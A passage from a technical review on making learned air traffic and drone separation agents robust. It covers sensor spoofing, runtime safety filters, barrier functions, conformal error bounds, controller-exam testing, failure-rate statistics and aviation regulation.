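Every version of the module improved on the original agents, but the full module was never the best, and in sectors C and D it did worse than either part alone. It helped most in dense traffic. It raised the score in sector C from 18.80 to 29.20 when aircraft entered 2.6 to 3 minutes apart, but by at most two aircraft in any sector when they entered 6 to 10 minutes apart.

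Measured uncertainty cannot explain the gain from dropout alone, because that version also runs five passes but picks one of the five actions at random, which gives each action the same chance as a single pass with dropout. The added randomness may itself have helped, for example by making two aircraft with mirror-image observations less likely to choose the same speed change. The module also never raises an alarm, so a narrow vote leads to an action just as a unanimous one does.

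Guo and colleagues intended the altered observations to handle sensor noise, but they describe no sensor errors in the tests. The results are therefore evidence of better performance in unfamiliar sectors, but they do not show how well the module handles bad data.

### Why agreement does not reveal bias

Suppose two drones must stay 100 metres apart and are on course to collide. A false satellite position places one of them 300 metres to the side of its true position, so they appear set to pass 300 metres apart. The agent checks its decision by repeating it with altered positions within 50 metres of the reported one. These give passing distances between 250 and 350 metres, so the agent chooses to hold speed every time. The drones collide even though all the decisions agree.

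Dropout and ensembles fail in the same way, because every network receives the same false position. They can detect a bias only if it makes the observation look unfamiliar, and an observation of a neighbouring aircraft passing at 300 metres looks ordinary.

Sampling a wider range of positions helps only partly. If the altered positions range evenly over 300 metres on either side, one in six shows a passing distance below 100 metres, so a majority vote will usually still hold speed. With five samples, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one shows a distance that short. A rule that slows the drone after any such sample would therefore work more often, but it would also slow the drone in many harmless encounters. A belief-based decision would instead weight the one-in-six chance by the severity of a collision, but it also requires a realistic model of how large the error can be.

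### Changing the action or changing the observation

Runtime filters can guard against a bias by assuming a maximum error and preparing for the worst case within that limit. In July 2026, Zongo and Wei compared two such filters on a nominal drone policy. They used the March study's traffic set-up, with about 65 drones per run and speed changes as the only actions.

Because the July model blends true and false states, R is the severity of the error here instead of its probability. The agent receives

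o = (1 − R)s + Rξ,

where s is the true state and ξ is the false one. The errors in o are therefore at most R times the limits of 60 metres and 2 metres per second. The filters do not know R. Developers choose an assumed severity, R_max, and the filter treats every state within that range of the observation as possible. With R_max = 0.7, the range is 42 metres per coordinate and 1.4 metres per second.

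Both filters then estimate the most dangerous possible state, the one with the lowest value of

h = |r|² − 100² + α r·v.

Here r is the relative position of the two drones in metres, v is their relative velocity, and α, in seconds, sets how much their closing speed counts. The last term is negative while the drones are approaching each other. To find the worst case, the filter moves the drones towards each other by the full error along each axis and changes their speeds so that they close faster.

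This shortcut can give the wrong answer at close range. If two drones appear 10 metres apart along one axis, moving each 42 metres towards the other makes them pass and end up 74 metres apart on that axis, although the smallest possible distance is zero.

The action filter uses the estimate to check the policy's choice. It predicts h one second ahead for slowing down, holding speed and speeding up, and permits any action that would lower h by no more than 20 per cent. It then selects the permitted action closest to the policy's own. If no action is permitted, it takes the one with the highest predicted h.

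Suppose the worst-case estimate puts a neighbour 280 metres straight ahead, closing at 20 metres per second. With α = 5, h is 40,400, so its next value must be at least 32,320. Holding speed would give 31,600, which is too low, and slowing down would give about 36,060. If the policy chooses to hold speed, the filter slows the drone instead.

The observation filter replaces the reported positions and speeds with the worst-case ones but never overrides the policy, which responds as if those values were true.

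### What the filters achieved

Zongo and Wei ran 100 simulated episodes for each setting and counted NMACs (approaches within 100 metres). The table gives NMACs per episode for the observation filter with R_max = 0.7 and α = 5.

| Severity R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
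| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over the severity levels, the filter cut NMACs from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. On exact data, however, NMACs rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. The difference of 6 has a standard error of about 3, so chance may explain part of it.

The assumed error has to be roughly right. With R_max = 0.1, the filter helped little once R reached 0.25. With R_max = 1, the policy had more NMACs on exact data than it did without the filter. Zongo and Wei suggest R_max values of 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs, but a delivery flight may pass through both.

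The action filter made no measurable difference at any R_max. With R_max = 1, it overrode nearly every decision when the actual errors were small, without making the drones safer. Raising α made the action filter worse, and at α = 20 the drones did worse than with no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well for every α from 1 to 20.

Zongo and Wei attribute the contrast to the time horizon of each filter. The action filter evaluates one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds, and an override can interrupt such a sequence. They don't take this as evidence against action filters in general, because theirs used a hand-designed h and was applied to a policy trained without it.

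The test also favoured the observation filter, which always moved neighbours closer and so partly reversed the simulated errors. The filter would worsen position errors that made a neighbour appear too close, but Zongo and Wei did not test these. They note that false headings, which they also did not test, could defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

Compared with the robust policy of Zongo and colleagues, the filter needs no retraining and covers a constant bias as well as a brief error, provided the bias stays within the assumed limit. The robust policy, however, needs no R_max in operation. Zongo and Wei expect the two methods to complement each other but have not combined them. The combination could be overcautious, because a policy that already leaves extra room would receive observations that make every neighbour look closer.

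### What barrier functions guarantee

The function h in the July study is a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If a system starts in a safe state and every action keeps h from falling too fast, h never becomes negative. This guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned, so Zongo and Wei think action filtering could still suit regulators who require a formal proof.

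The guarantee requires the true state, a correct prediction of both aircraft's movements and at least one permitted action. In the July results with R_max = 1, the assumed errors covered all the simulated ones and a permitted action almost always existed, yet NMACs continued at about the usual rate. One possible reason is that the filter's prediction assumes the neighbour keeps its speed. Another is that the rule only requires h to recover gradually if it is already negative.

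False positives break the first requirement. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) restores the safety guarantee for errors within a known bound by making the safety condition stricter. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) guarantees that the system stays in the original safe region when errors are small, but only in an enlarged region when they are larger. For drones, a guaranteed separation of 100 metres might shrink to 80. If a spoofer shifts a position by more than the assumed bound, neither guarantee applies.

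A filter can also fail to settle on an action. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compared filters on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. At an error level of 0.3 metres, the quadrotor collided in 17.7 per cent of 1,000 flights with a standard barrier function. With filters that added a safety term to the condition at the estimated position, it collided in 3.8 to 15.7 per cent.

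With a filter that required one action to be safe for every possible position, the quadrotor had no collisions but failed to reach its goal in time in 2 per cent of flights. Such a filter has trouble when the obstacle could be on either side, because steering left is safe for some positions and unsafe for others. A drone that can change only its speed has a similar problem if it is unclear whether it or a neighbour will reach a junction first.

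Rober and colleagues' two proposed filters had no collisions or timeouts. Both allow for the worst case in how the safety margin changes by itself, but steer according to the estimated position. One replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network and has no formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also tried the trained version on a four-legged robot whose position estimate had a fixed 15-centimetre bias and drifted by up to 18 per cent of the distance travelled. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven of ten with a standard barrier function. They had set the error bound to cover the bias and grow with the drift. For an aircraft under a spoofing attack, the rate at which the bound should grow would be unknown.

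### Error bounds from past data

Conformal prediction calculates an error bound from recorded data instead of assuming one. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, combine it with a type of barrier function. They collect M runs in which the true state is known, record the largest estimation error in each run and sort these errors. For a permitted failure probability α (not the α in h), the bound is the error at position

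k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. A new run then stays within the bound at every sampling time with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

The errors can have any distribution and persist throughout a run. But the calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A run with spoofing is not exchangeable with calibration runs without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026), which uses the same method to guide aircraft during refuelling, acknowledges that this assumption often fails in practice.

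A safety filter can also violate the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a conformal bound to decide when to switch from the normal controller to a safe one. Its ensemble version applies the same rule to several learned estimates of safety. The assumption may fail because the filter can switch controllers in a different pattern in operation than it did during calibration.

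Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over runs. If 90 per cent of flights cross open country and always stay within the bound, while the other 10 per cent pass between tall buildings and stay within it half the time, the overall rate is still 95 per cent. Very small failure probabilities also require many calibration runs. A bound with a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, the integrity limit for ADS-B positions, would need about 10 million.

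*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the method after every outcome. In the version analysed by Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, the bound q changes by

q ← q + η(e − α),

where η is a step size, and e is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches α however the errors behave.

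This guarantees little about any particular minute. Suppose α is 0.05, η is 5 metres and the bound is 60 metres when a spoofer suddenly shifts a position by 300 metres. Each miss raises the bound by 4.75 metres, so the bound needs 51 misses to cover the shift, which takes 51 seconds at one report a second. Larger steps would shorten this delay but make the bound fluctuate more in normal conditions. Gui and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain point, tighter control of the long-run miss rate makes coverage at individual moments less accurate when the data are well behaved.

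The method also needs the true position after each prediction. If it checks a spoofed receiver against that receiver's own later reports, the errors appear small, so the bound shrinks by 15 metres a minute while the real error remains.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a conformal filter on a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16. The filter predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, adds an error margin and changes the throttle if the worst case would miss the target speed range. In the hardest tests, with noise, delay and a changed aircraft model, the controller met its target in 12 of 20 runs without a filter, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes and 19 with the conformal filter. The gain over no filter is fairly convincing, but the gain over the simple limit could be chance. The 95 per cent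 success rate is a test result without a conformal guarantee, because the filter was calibrated in normal conditions.

### The cost of caution

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a method for planning aircraft trajectories, converts a bound on each aircraft's position error directly into a larger separation distance. If each position is wrong by at most 60 metres, two drones that appear at least 220 metres apart are really at least 100 metres apart. If each error exceeds 60 metres with a probability of 1 per cent, the guarantee fails at most 2 per cent of the time, even if the errors are related. The 120-metre margin more than doubles the required distance for drones. For airliners with errors of up to 93 metres, the same calculation adds only 2 per cent to the 5-mile minimum.

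Most of a filter's interventions can be needless even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose the policy is about to make a dangerous mistake in 10 of 10,000 decisions. A filter that catches 90 per cent of these mistakes and wrongly intervenes in 2 per cent of the other decisions makes 9 useful interventions and about 200 needless ones. Each needless speed change wastes time and can disturb other traffic. In the F-16 tests, the conformal filter lengthened the time to reach a new airspeed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds in normal conditions. Zongo and Wei expect their observation filter to lengthen flights too, but did not measure by how much.

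Filters can also interfere with one another. Suppose drones fly east along one route, 150 metres apart, and each has an observation filter with R_max = 0.7. The filter makes the neighbours ahead and behind appear 84 metres closer, so both gaps look like 66 metres. Each drone then appears too close to both neighbours, and slowing down to widen the gap ahead narrows the gap behind. The next drone then has to slow as well, and the slowing can spread back along the route, like braking on a motorway. To keep the apparent gaps above 100 metres, the drones would have to fly 184 metres apart, so about 46 per cent fewer would fit on the route than at a true spacing of 100 metres.

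### What takes over

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take control. For airliners, this can be a human controller, because a conflict six minutes away leaves time to examine the traffic and issue a clearance. Two drones that approach head-on at 20 metres per second each and detect each other at 500 metres are only 100 metres apart ten seconds later. A remote operator could hardly understand the situation that quickly, so the drones need an automatic fallback.

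Whether a simpler algorithm is a safer fallback depends on what caused the alarm. A geometric method such as Modified Voltage Potential may well do better than the policy in an unfamiliar traffic pattern, but if the alarm results from false positions, the geometric method would use the same false positions. The fallback then needs other information. For example, aircraft can use air-pressure altimeters, which do not depend on satellite navigation, to move to separate altitudes if those are free.

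Developers also have to make sure that the fallback is still possible when the agent needs it. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that permits an action only if a known backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, allowing for bounded errors in the estimated state. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) used a related method on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera. A fail-safe clearance works on a similar principle. In traffic, however, the backup manoeuvre also has to be safe if neighbouring aircraft start their own backup manoeuvres at the same time.

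The alarm threshold determines how often the fallback takes over. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets this threshold with conformal prediction for a robot that must not spill a bottle. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance of accepting an action that causes a spill is at most a chosen limit α. Lowering α makes the robot use its fallback more often.

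Jamming can trigger many alarms at once. If agents had been controlling the fifty or so aircraft disrupted over the Netherlands and had all handed control to the same few controllers, each controller would have received more traffic just as the surveillance data became less reliable. A fallback for a whole region therefore has to work without controllers attending to each aircraft individually, for instance by stopping new departures and keeping aircraft already in the air on separate levels. The agents also need a rule for taking control back, such as waiting for several minutes of consistent data, or they could switch in and out of the fallback whenever the signal briefly improves.

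## Testing agents in realistic traffic and what the tests can prove

Most results so far come from simulations in which researchers scored their own agents, usually by counting losses of separation. Project Bluebird, the partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter that built the digital twin of London's airspace, also tested agents with an exam for trainee controllers.

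### An exam designed for people

New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, while staff play the pilots over a voice link. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for software in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Agents can use the practice exercises freely, but the exam exercises stay hidden until the test, as they do for human trainees.

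The exam for agents covers four competencies:

- Safety means keeping aircraft 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart with the fail-safe clearances described earlier.
- Controlling means getting aircraft through the sector with well-judged turns, climbs and descents.
- Planning means noticing future conflicts and preparing for them early.
- Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed altitude.

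In the human course, trainees are also graded on communication and human factors, which Carvell and colleagues left out. The agents send text commands through a software interface and never have to detect when a pilot reads back the wrong altitude.

Each agent controls three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor grades every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. No fixed score guarantees a pass, and one small error rarely leads to failure, but a pattern of errors can.

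Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agree by having at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.64, far higher than for randomly shuffled scores. The instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. Their agreement was only partial, so a borderline agent could receive different grades from different instructors.

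### Two rounds of results

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon represents each flight as a list of waypoints and altitudes and improves these lists with an evolutionary search. Hawk took the exam again in August after its developers revised the rules.

| Agent and round | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
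|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved as a direct result of the assessors' comments. In January, it missed agreed exit altitudes three times and planned only for the short term. Its developers then made it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed altitude.

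However, the second round was probably not a fully independent test. Carvell and colleagues describe three exam exercises, so both rounds seem to have used the same ones. By the second round, the developers had read detailed criticism of Hawk's performance in them. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after the second round. It lacked only one competency, but that competency was safety. Pepper and colleagues mention that developers have built agents with the twin using reinforcement learning, but neither round included one, so the exam provides no direct evidence yet about learned agents.

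### How much noise the exam contained

The exam runs contained little sensor or traffic noise. Carvell and colleagues describe no position errors and no delayed or missing reports. Aircraft without a working transponder appear in the twin as if they had one, and agents don't have to check whether a reported altitude is correct.

The aircraft follow a model that copies the training college's simulator, not the random performance model that the twin uses for real sectors. In the three exam exercises, aircraft positions in the copy differed from those in the original simulator by an average of 0.17 to 0.26 miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. These differences do not affect the agent because it receives the twin's own positions.

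Exercises with random aircraft performance are planned for a later version. Users can switch off the wind if an agent cannot handle it, and Carvell and colleagues do not state whether it was on in the reported runs. The agreements with neighbouring sectors never change, and an agent can send several instructions at the same time, which is impossible on a shared radio frequency.

Even so, the exam can expose an agent that is poorly prepared for noise, because assessors judge what could have gone wrong. Neither Falcon nor Hawk had any losses of separation, so a test that counted only those would have given both agents a perfect score. But Falcon's assessor found several situations in which the agent had not ensured safety, and Hawk's assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. If all six failures occurred in the same three runs, that is one every 15 minutes.

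This judgement is a limited test of robustness to noise. An assessor can see that a climb leaves no room for a slow aircraft, but not how the agent would respond to a position that is wrong by half a mile, because the exercises include no such errors. Measuring that response would require rerunning the exercises with errors added.

Real control centres also lose other kinds of data. On 8 September 2026, a software fault brought down the flight data system at the London centre. NATS restricted traffic to keep it safe and handled 6,094 flights that day instead of the expected 8,000 or so (NATS, 2026). In the twin, flight plans and agreed exit altitudes come from the operational system that manages this kind of data. An agent that relies on them would need a safe way to continue or hand over if they were lost. The exam does not test whether it has one.

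### The reinforcement learning agent that stacks its actions

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent in the same twin. They wanted it to issue a few large instructions, as controllers do, instead of constant small corrections.

The agent can turn an aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Every turn triggers a penalty that fades over one minute. Two turns a minute apart each incur the full penalty, but two in quick succession incur less in total because their penalty periods mostly overlap, so the agent learns to issue turns in bursts. In use, a program queries the policy repeatedly before the aircraft moves and adds up the answers, so seven right turns become "turn right 70 degrees".

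In tests with two aircraft and no collision avoidance, the penalty reduced the number of instructions per run from 113 to 14.5, and stacking reduced it to 7.2.

For collision avoidance, the agent also received a safety reward at each step, before weighting, of

(d/150 − 1) exp(−(m/5)²).

Here d is the present distance between the aircraft in miles, and m is the closest distance the simulator predicts if they carry on as they are. For aircraft 60 miles apart, the reward is −0.6 if they are heading for a collision, −0.22 if they will pass 5 miles apart and −0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart. The reward therefore penalizes a dangerous course long before the aircraft meet. This is closer to fail-safe control than the rewards of Brittain and Wei, which depend only on the present distance.

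The tests took place in an artificial sector with two identical Boeing 757s, both at 30,000 feet. The routes and starting positions varied at random. The agent received exact inputs, including the distance and direction between the aircraft. Carvell and colleagues describe no sensor noise, pilot delay or variation in aircraft performance.

With stacking, the agent had one loss of separation in 100 runs. An agent that chose from 37 actions, including turns of up to 90 degrees, had nine after a similar amount of training. If both had the same true rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2 per cent of the time. But the comparison covers only one trained policy of each kind.

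The avoidance agent issued an average of 81 instructions per run, or about 41 per aircraft. That is more than the limit of 30 per aircraft that its reward encouraged, and far more than a controller would give. In the example that Carvell and colleagues illustrate, the agent needed only seven.

Stacking may also make the agent more sensitive to sensor noise. It bases all seven decisions on the same report, instead of on a new report every 6 seconds, so one false position could produce a 70-degree turn. Carvell and colleagues consider it an advantage that the traffic does not change while the agent builds up an instruction, which is true if the report is accurate. Testing the agent on noisy positions, with and without stacking, would show whether the loss of fresh reports matters.

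### A learned policy on a Cessna Caravan

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how a reinforcement learning policy guided a full-size aircraft in 2021. The aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan turboprop, flew near Moses Lake in Washington State. In each two-aircraft encounter, the Caravan had to keep its distance from the other aircraft, called the intruder, and then return to its route.

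The policy trained on about a million simulated encounters in a flat area 20 kilometres across, with a minimum separation of 1,000 metres. It observed the speeds and headings of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the goal. In flight, these values came from ADS-B and a GPS receiver. Training assumed that the values were known perfectly and that the intruder never changed course or speed.

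The policy guided the aircraft by supplying waypoints for the autopilot to follow. On request, the system ran the policy forward in the training simulator and converted the resulting path into waypoints 20 seconds apart, covering 400 seconds. The autopilot corrected for differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one. For extra margin, the simulated aircraft could turn at only 3 degrees per second, although the Caravan could manage 5.

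This protects against errors in how the Caravan flies, but not against errors in the data about the intruder. The plan stays fixed until a separate monitor requests a new one. If the intruder's reported velocity is wrong by 2 metres per second and the aircraft meet after 100 seconds, the intruder will be 200 metres from its expected position, a fifth of the minimum separation.

In over 10,000 simulated encounters, the policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft too close together. Osipychev and colleagues consider the failure rate too high for the system to work alone and call for an added safety layer. With so many runs, the sampling uncertainty in the 98 per cent figure is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the result applies only to the mix of encounters the researchers generated.

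The flight itself is much weaker evidence. Osipychev and colleagues do not report the number of flights or encounters, or the distances achieved, and they leave the flight data to another paper. The demonstration shows that a learned policy can work with real sensors and a real autopilot, but not how often it succeeds or how much sensor error it can tolerate.

Engineers later examined one of the networks flown in this programme with a model checker, a program that either proves a property for a whole range of inputs or finds a counterexample. This network controlled only the turn rate and had a minimum separation of 2,000 metres. The engineers checked moments when the aircraft were exactly that far apart and a suitable turn would still prevent a breach. At every intruder angle they sampled, the checker found cases where the network turned the wrong way or not enough. In five of six standard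 encounters, such as a head-on approach, the network could also respond unexpectedly.

They also tested sensitivity to small errors at five sample points. At one of them, changing the scaled inputs by up to 0.02 switched the network's output from a hard left to a right turn. For the inputs that are angles, 0.02 is 3.6 degrees, or a sideways shift of about 125 metres for an intruder 2 kilometres away. Multipath or spoofing could cause an error of that size. A network that had flown successfully could therefore still have dangerous responses that had not appeared in flight.

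### Later flights and live traffic

Another Caravan, Reliable Robotics' automated Cessna 208B, has since flown deliberate encounters on approaches to Hollister Airport in California, but with ACAS X instead of a learned agent. A remote pilot about 50 miles away commanded the aircraft while a crewed Cessna 182 flew converging paths, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights*. The engineers planned the paths with safety margins that strictly limited how the aircraft could fly near their closest approach, so flight tests of this kind cannot include the encounters that matter most.

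Reliable's test flights confirmed that ACAS X behaves differently near airports than en route, according to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026). A success rate measured en route may therefore not apply to an approach, even with the same aircraft and software.

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in simulated dogfights over California. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but never had to. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns control barrier functions on the same aircraft. These flights support the use of an independent override, but dogfighting is a very different problem from separating airliners in a sector.

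For ground-based agents, a shadow trial would be a safer step than a flight test. The agent would receive live traffic and choose clearances, but nobody would send them to the aircraft. This would expose the agent to real sensor errors, gaps and unexpected pilot behaviour at no risk. The London twin has a live data feed that could support such a trial.

However, it could not fully test the agent's decisions. If, for example, the agent would turn an aircraft left but the human controller lets it continue, the real flight no longer shows what the agent's choice would have led to, so the twin has to simulate the rest. The longer the simulation runs, the more the result depends on the twin's aircraft model instead of the live data.

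### What zero failures can prove

The limit of about 3 per cent given earlier for 100 runs without a failure comes from a short calculation. If the true probability of failure per run is p, the chance of getting through n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

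For 100 runs without a failure, the limit is 2.95 per cent. With one failure in 100 runs, as with the action-stacking agent, it rises to 4.7 per cent. By the same reasoning, Falcon's three exam runs, which lasted an hour and a half in total without a loss of separation, are compatible with a true rate of up to two losses an hour.

Runs also have to be independent. If researchers make 100 runs from ten days of traffic and all the runs from a given day succeed or fail together, they have only ten independent results. The upper limit is then 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

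Air traffic control has to meet a much stricter standard. ICAO's usual target for assessing separation standards is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from collisions in each dimension (along the track, sideways and vertical). To demonstrate this rate directly in one dimension with 95 per cent confidence, an agent would need

3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million flight hours

without a fatal collision. NATS handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year. If each contributed one hour, the demonstration would take 240 years, and a single accident would lengthen it by more than half.

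A simulator could produce those hours. At 50 times real time, the twin generates 500 flight hours every hour for a sector with ten aircraft. A thousand copies running in parallel would reach 600 million flight hours in about 50 days. But this would show only that the agent meets the target in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't include spoofing, the 600 million hours wouldn't test how the agent handles it.

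Researchers can reduce the number of test hours by counting a more common event, such as loss of separation. If one loss of separation in 10,000 leads to a fatal accident, the target allows 5 × 10⁻⁵ losses per flight hour, and 60,000 hours without a loss would be enough. But that ratio may not hold for a learned agent. In today's traffic, controllers, pilots and collision avoidance systems catch most errors before aircraft get very close. An agent acting on a false position might not notice the error, so a larger share of its losses of separation could end in a collision.

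### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling estimates the probability of rare failures with far fewer runs. Instead of drawing errors from their realistic distribution p(x), the simulator draws them from another distribution q(x), in which dangerous errors are common. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

P ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

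Suppose an agent fails whenever the position error in one direction exceeds 250 metres, and errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million, so even a million ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. If the simulator instead draws errors centred on 250 metres with the same standard deviation, half the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by the ratio of its error's probability density under the original distribution to its density under the shifted one, which is about 4 in a million at 250 metres. With 10,000 of these runs, the estimated failure probability has a standard error of about 2.4 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 billion runs to be as precise.

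This precision depends entirely on p(x). If the true standard deviation is 60 metres instead of 50, the probability of failure is over 50 times higher. If spoofing shifts the position by more than 250 metres on one flight in 1,000, the probability is at least 1 in 1,000, more than 3,000 times the estimate. More runs would not reveal either mistake, because the simulator would keep using the wrong distribution.

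The method also requires some idea of which errors cause failures. If the simulator draws only errors that move an aircraft to the right, and the agent is more vulnerable to errors to the left, the estimate will be precise but too low.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without this knowledge. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies it to aircraft collision avoidance and counts an NMAC (here, two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) as a failure. A second reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors or pilot responses. It earns a large reward for causing an NMAC and loses reward for unlikely disturbances, in proportion to the logarithm of their probability. It therefore looks for the most likely way to make the system fail.

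For example, one attack might need a single error of 4 standard deviations, while another needs four successive errors of 1 standard deviation in the same direction. If the errors are independent and normal, the large error lowers the log probability density by 4²/2 = 8 relative to no error, and the four small ones lower it by 4 × 1²/2 = 2 in total. If both attacks cause an NMAC, the search therefore ranks the series of small errors higher, which resembles a drifting bias. The formula that Zongo and colleagues used to train their drones instead moves every input to its limit, however unlikely the combination.

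The search produces a list of likely failures that developers can study and repair, but not a failure rate. If it finds nothing, the agent may be safe, or the search may have been too short. The choice of simulated disturbances also limits what the search can find. If the simulator cannot make reports disappear, the search cannot show what the agent does without them, and if it treats successive errors as independent, a long-lasting bias will appear almost impossible.

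### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Developers of conventional aircraft software usually follow the DO-178 standard, tracing each piece of code to a requirement and showing that their tests have run all of it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that this doesn't work for neural networks because no line of code or individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn away from the intruder". Tests can run all the code and still miss most of the network's behaviour.

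Collins Aerospace recommends placing the network inside a runtime assurance system, in which monitors detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. The standards body ASTM describes this practice in F3269, for drones that contain complex functions. This shifts much of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and the backup, which are simpler but still need accurate data.

The European regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under the guidance, developers should define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and show that the training and test data cover it. They should also show that small input changes do not cause large output changes, test the system in adverse conditions, and monitor whether it stays within its domain during operation. The guidance is not binding, and EASA left reinforcement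 learning for a later edition. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which were more detailed.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but no test requirements. It distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. All the agents described here are fixed after training. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation.

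Pepper and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no detailed published standards existed for machine learning models or digital twins in air traffic management, and that it was unclear whether regulators should assess an agent and its twin separately or together. If developers train and test an agent in the same twin, an error in the twin can cause the agent to behave wrongly and also prevent the test from detecting the mistake.

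Their own answer so far is an assurance case for the twin, a structured argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For example, the claim that the twin is accurate is broken into narrower claims, including one about descending Boeing 737-800s, and the evidence for that one is the measured differences in descent time. A similar case for an agent could include the claim that it keeps aircraft apart when positions are wrong by up to 93 metres, the US accuracy limit for ADS-B. Developers would then have to state what happens beyond that limit.

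Standards for the systems that help uncrewed aircraft detect and avoid other aircraft are further along, but still incomplete. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* calls the lack of a system that works in all phases of flight a critical gap for commercial operations. The DO-365C standard includes an architecture that sends ground radar tracks to a processor on the aircraft, but this architecture had not been validated.

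The binding rules mostly cover the equipment and people around a learned agent. US law limits the errors in ADS-B broadcasts, and UK law sets the training requirements from which NATS derives its basic course. The exam draws on those requirements through the course, but they apply to human trainees. An agent that passed the exam would have shown some of the skills of a student controller at the end of basic training, but it would still not be approved to control traffic.
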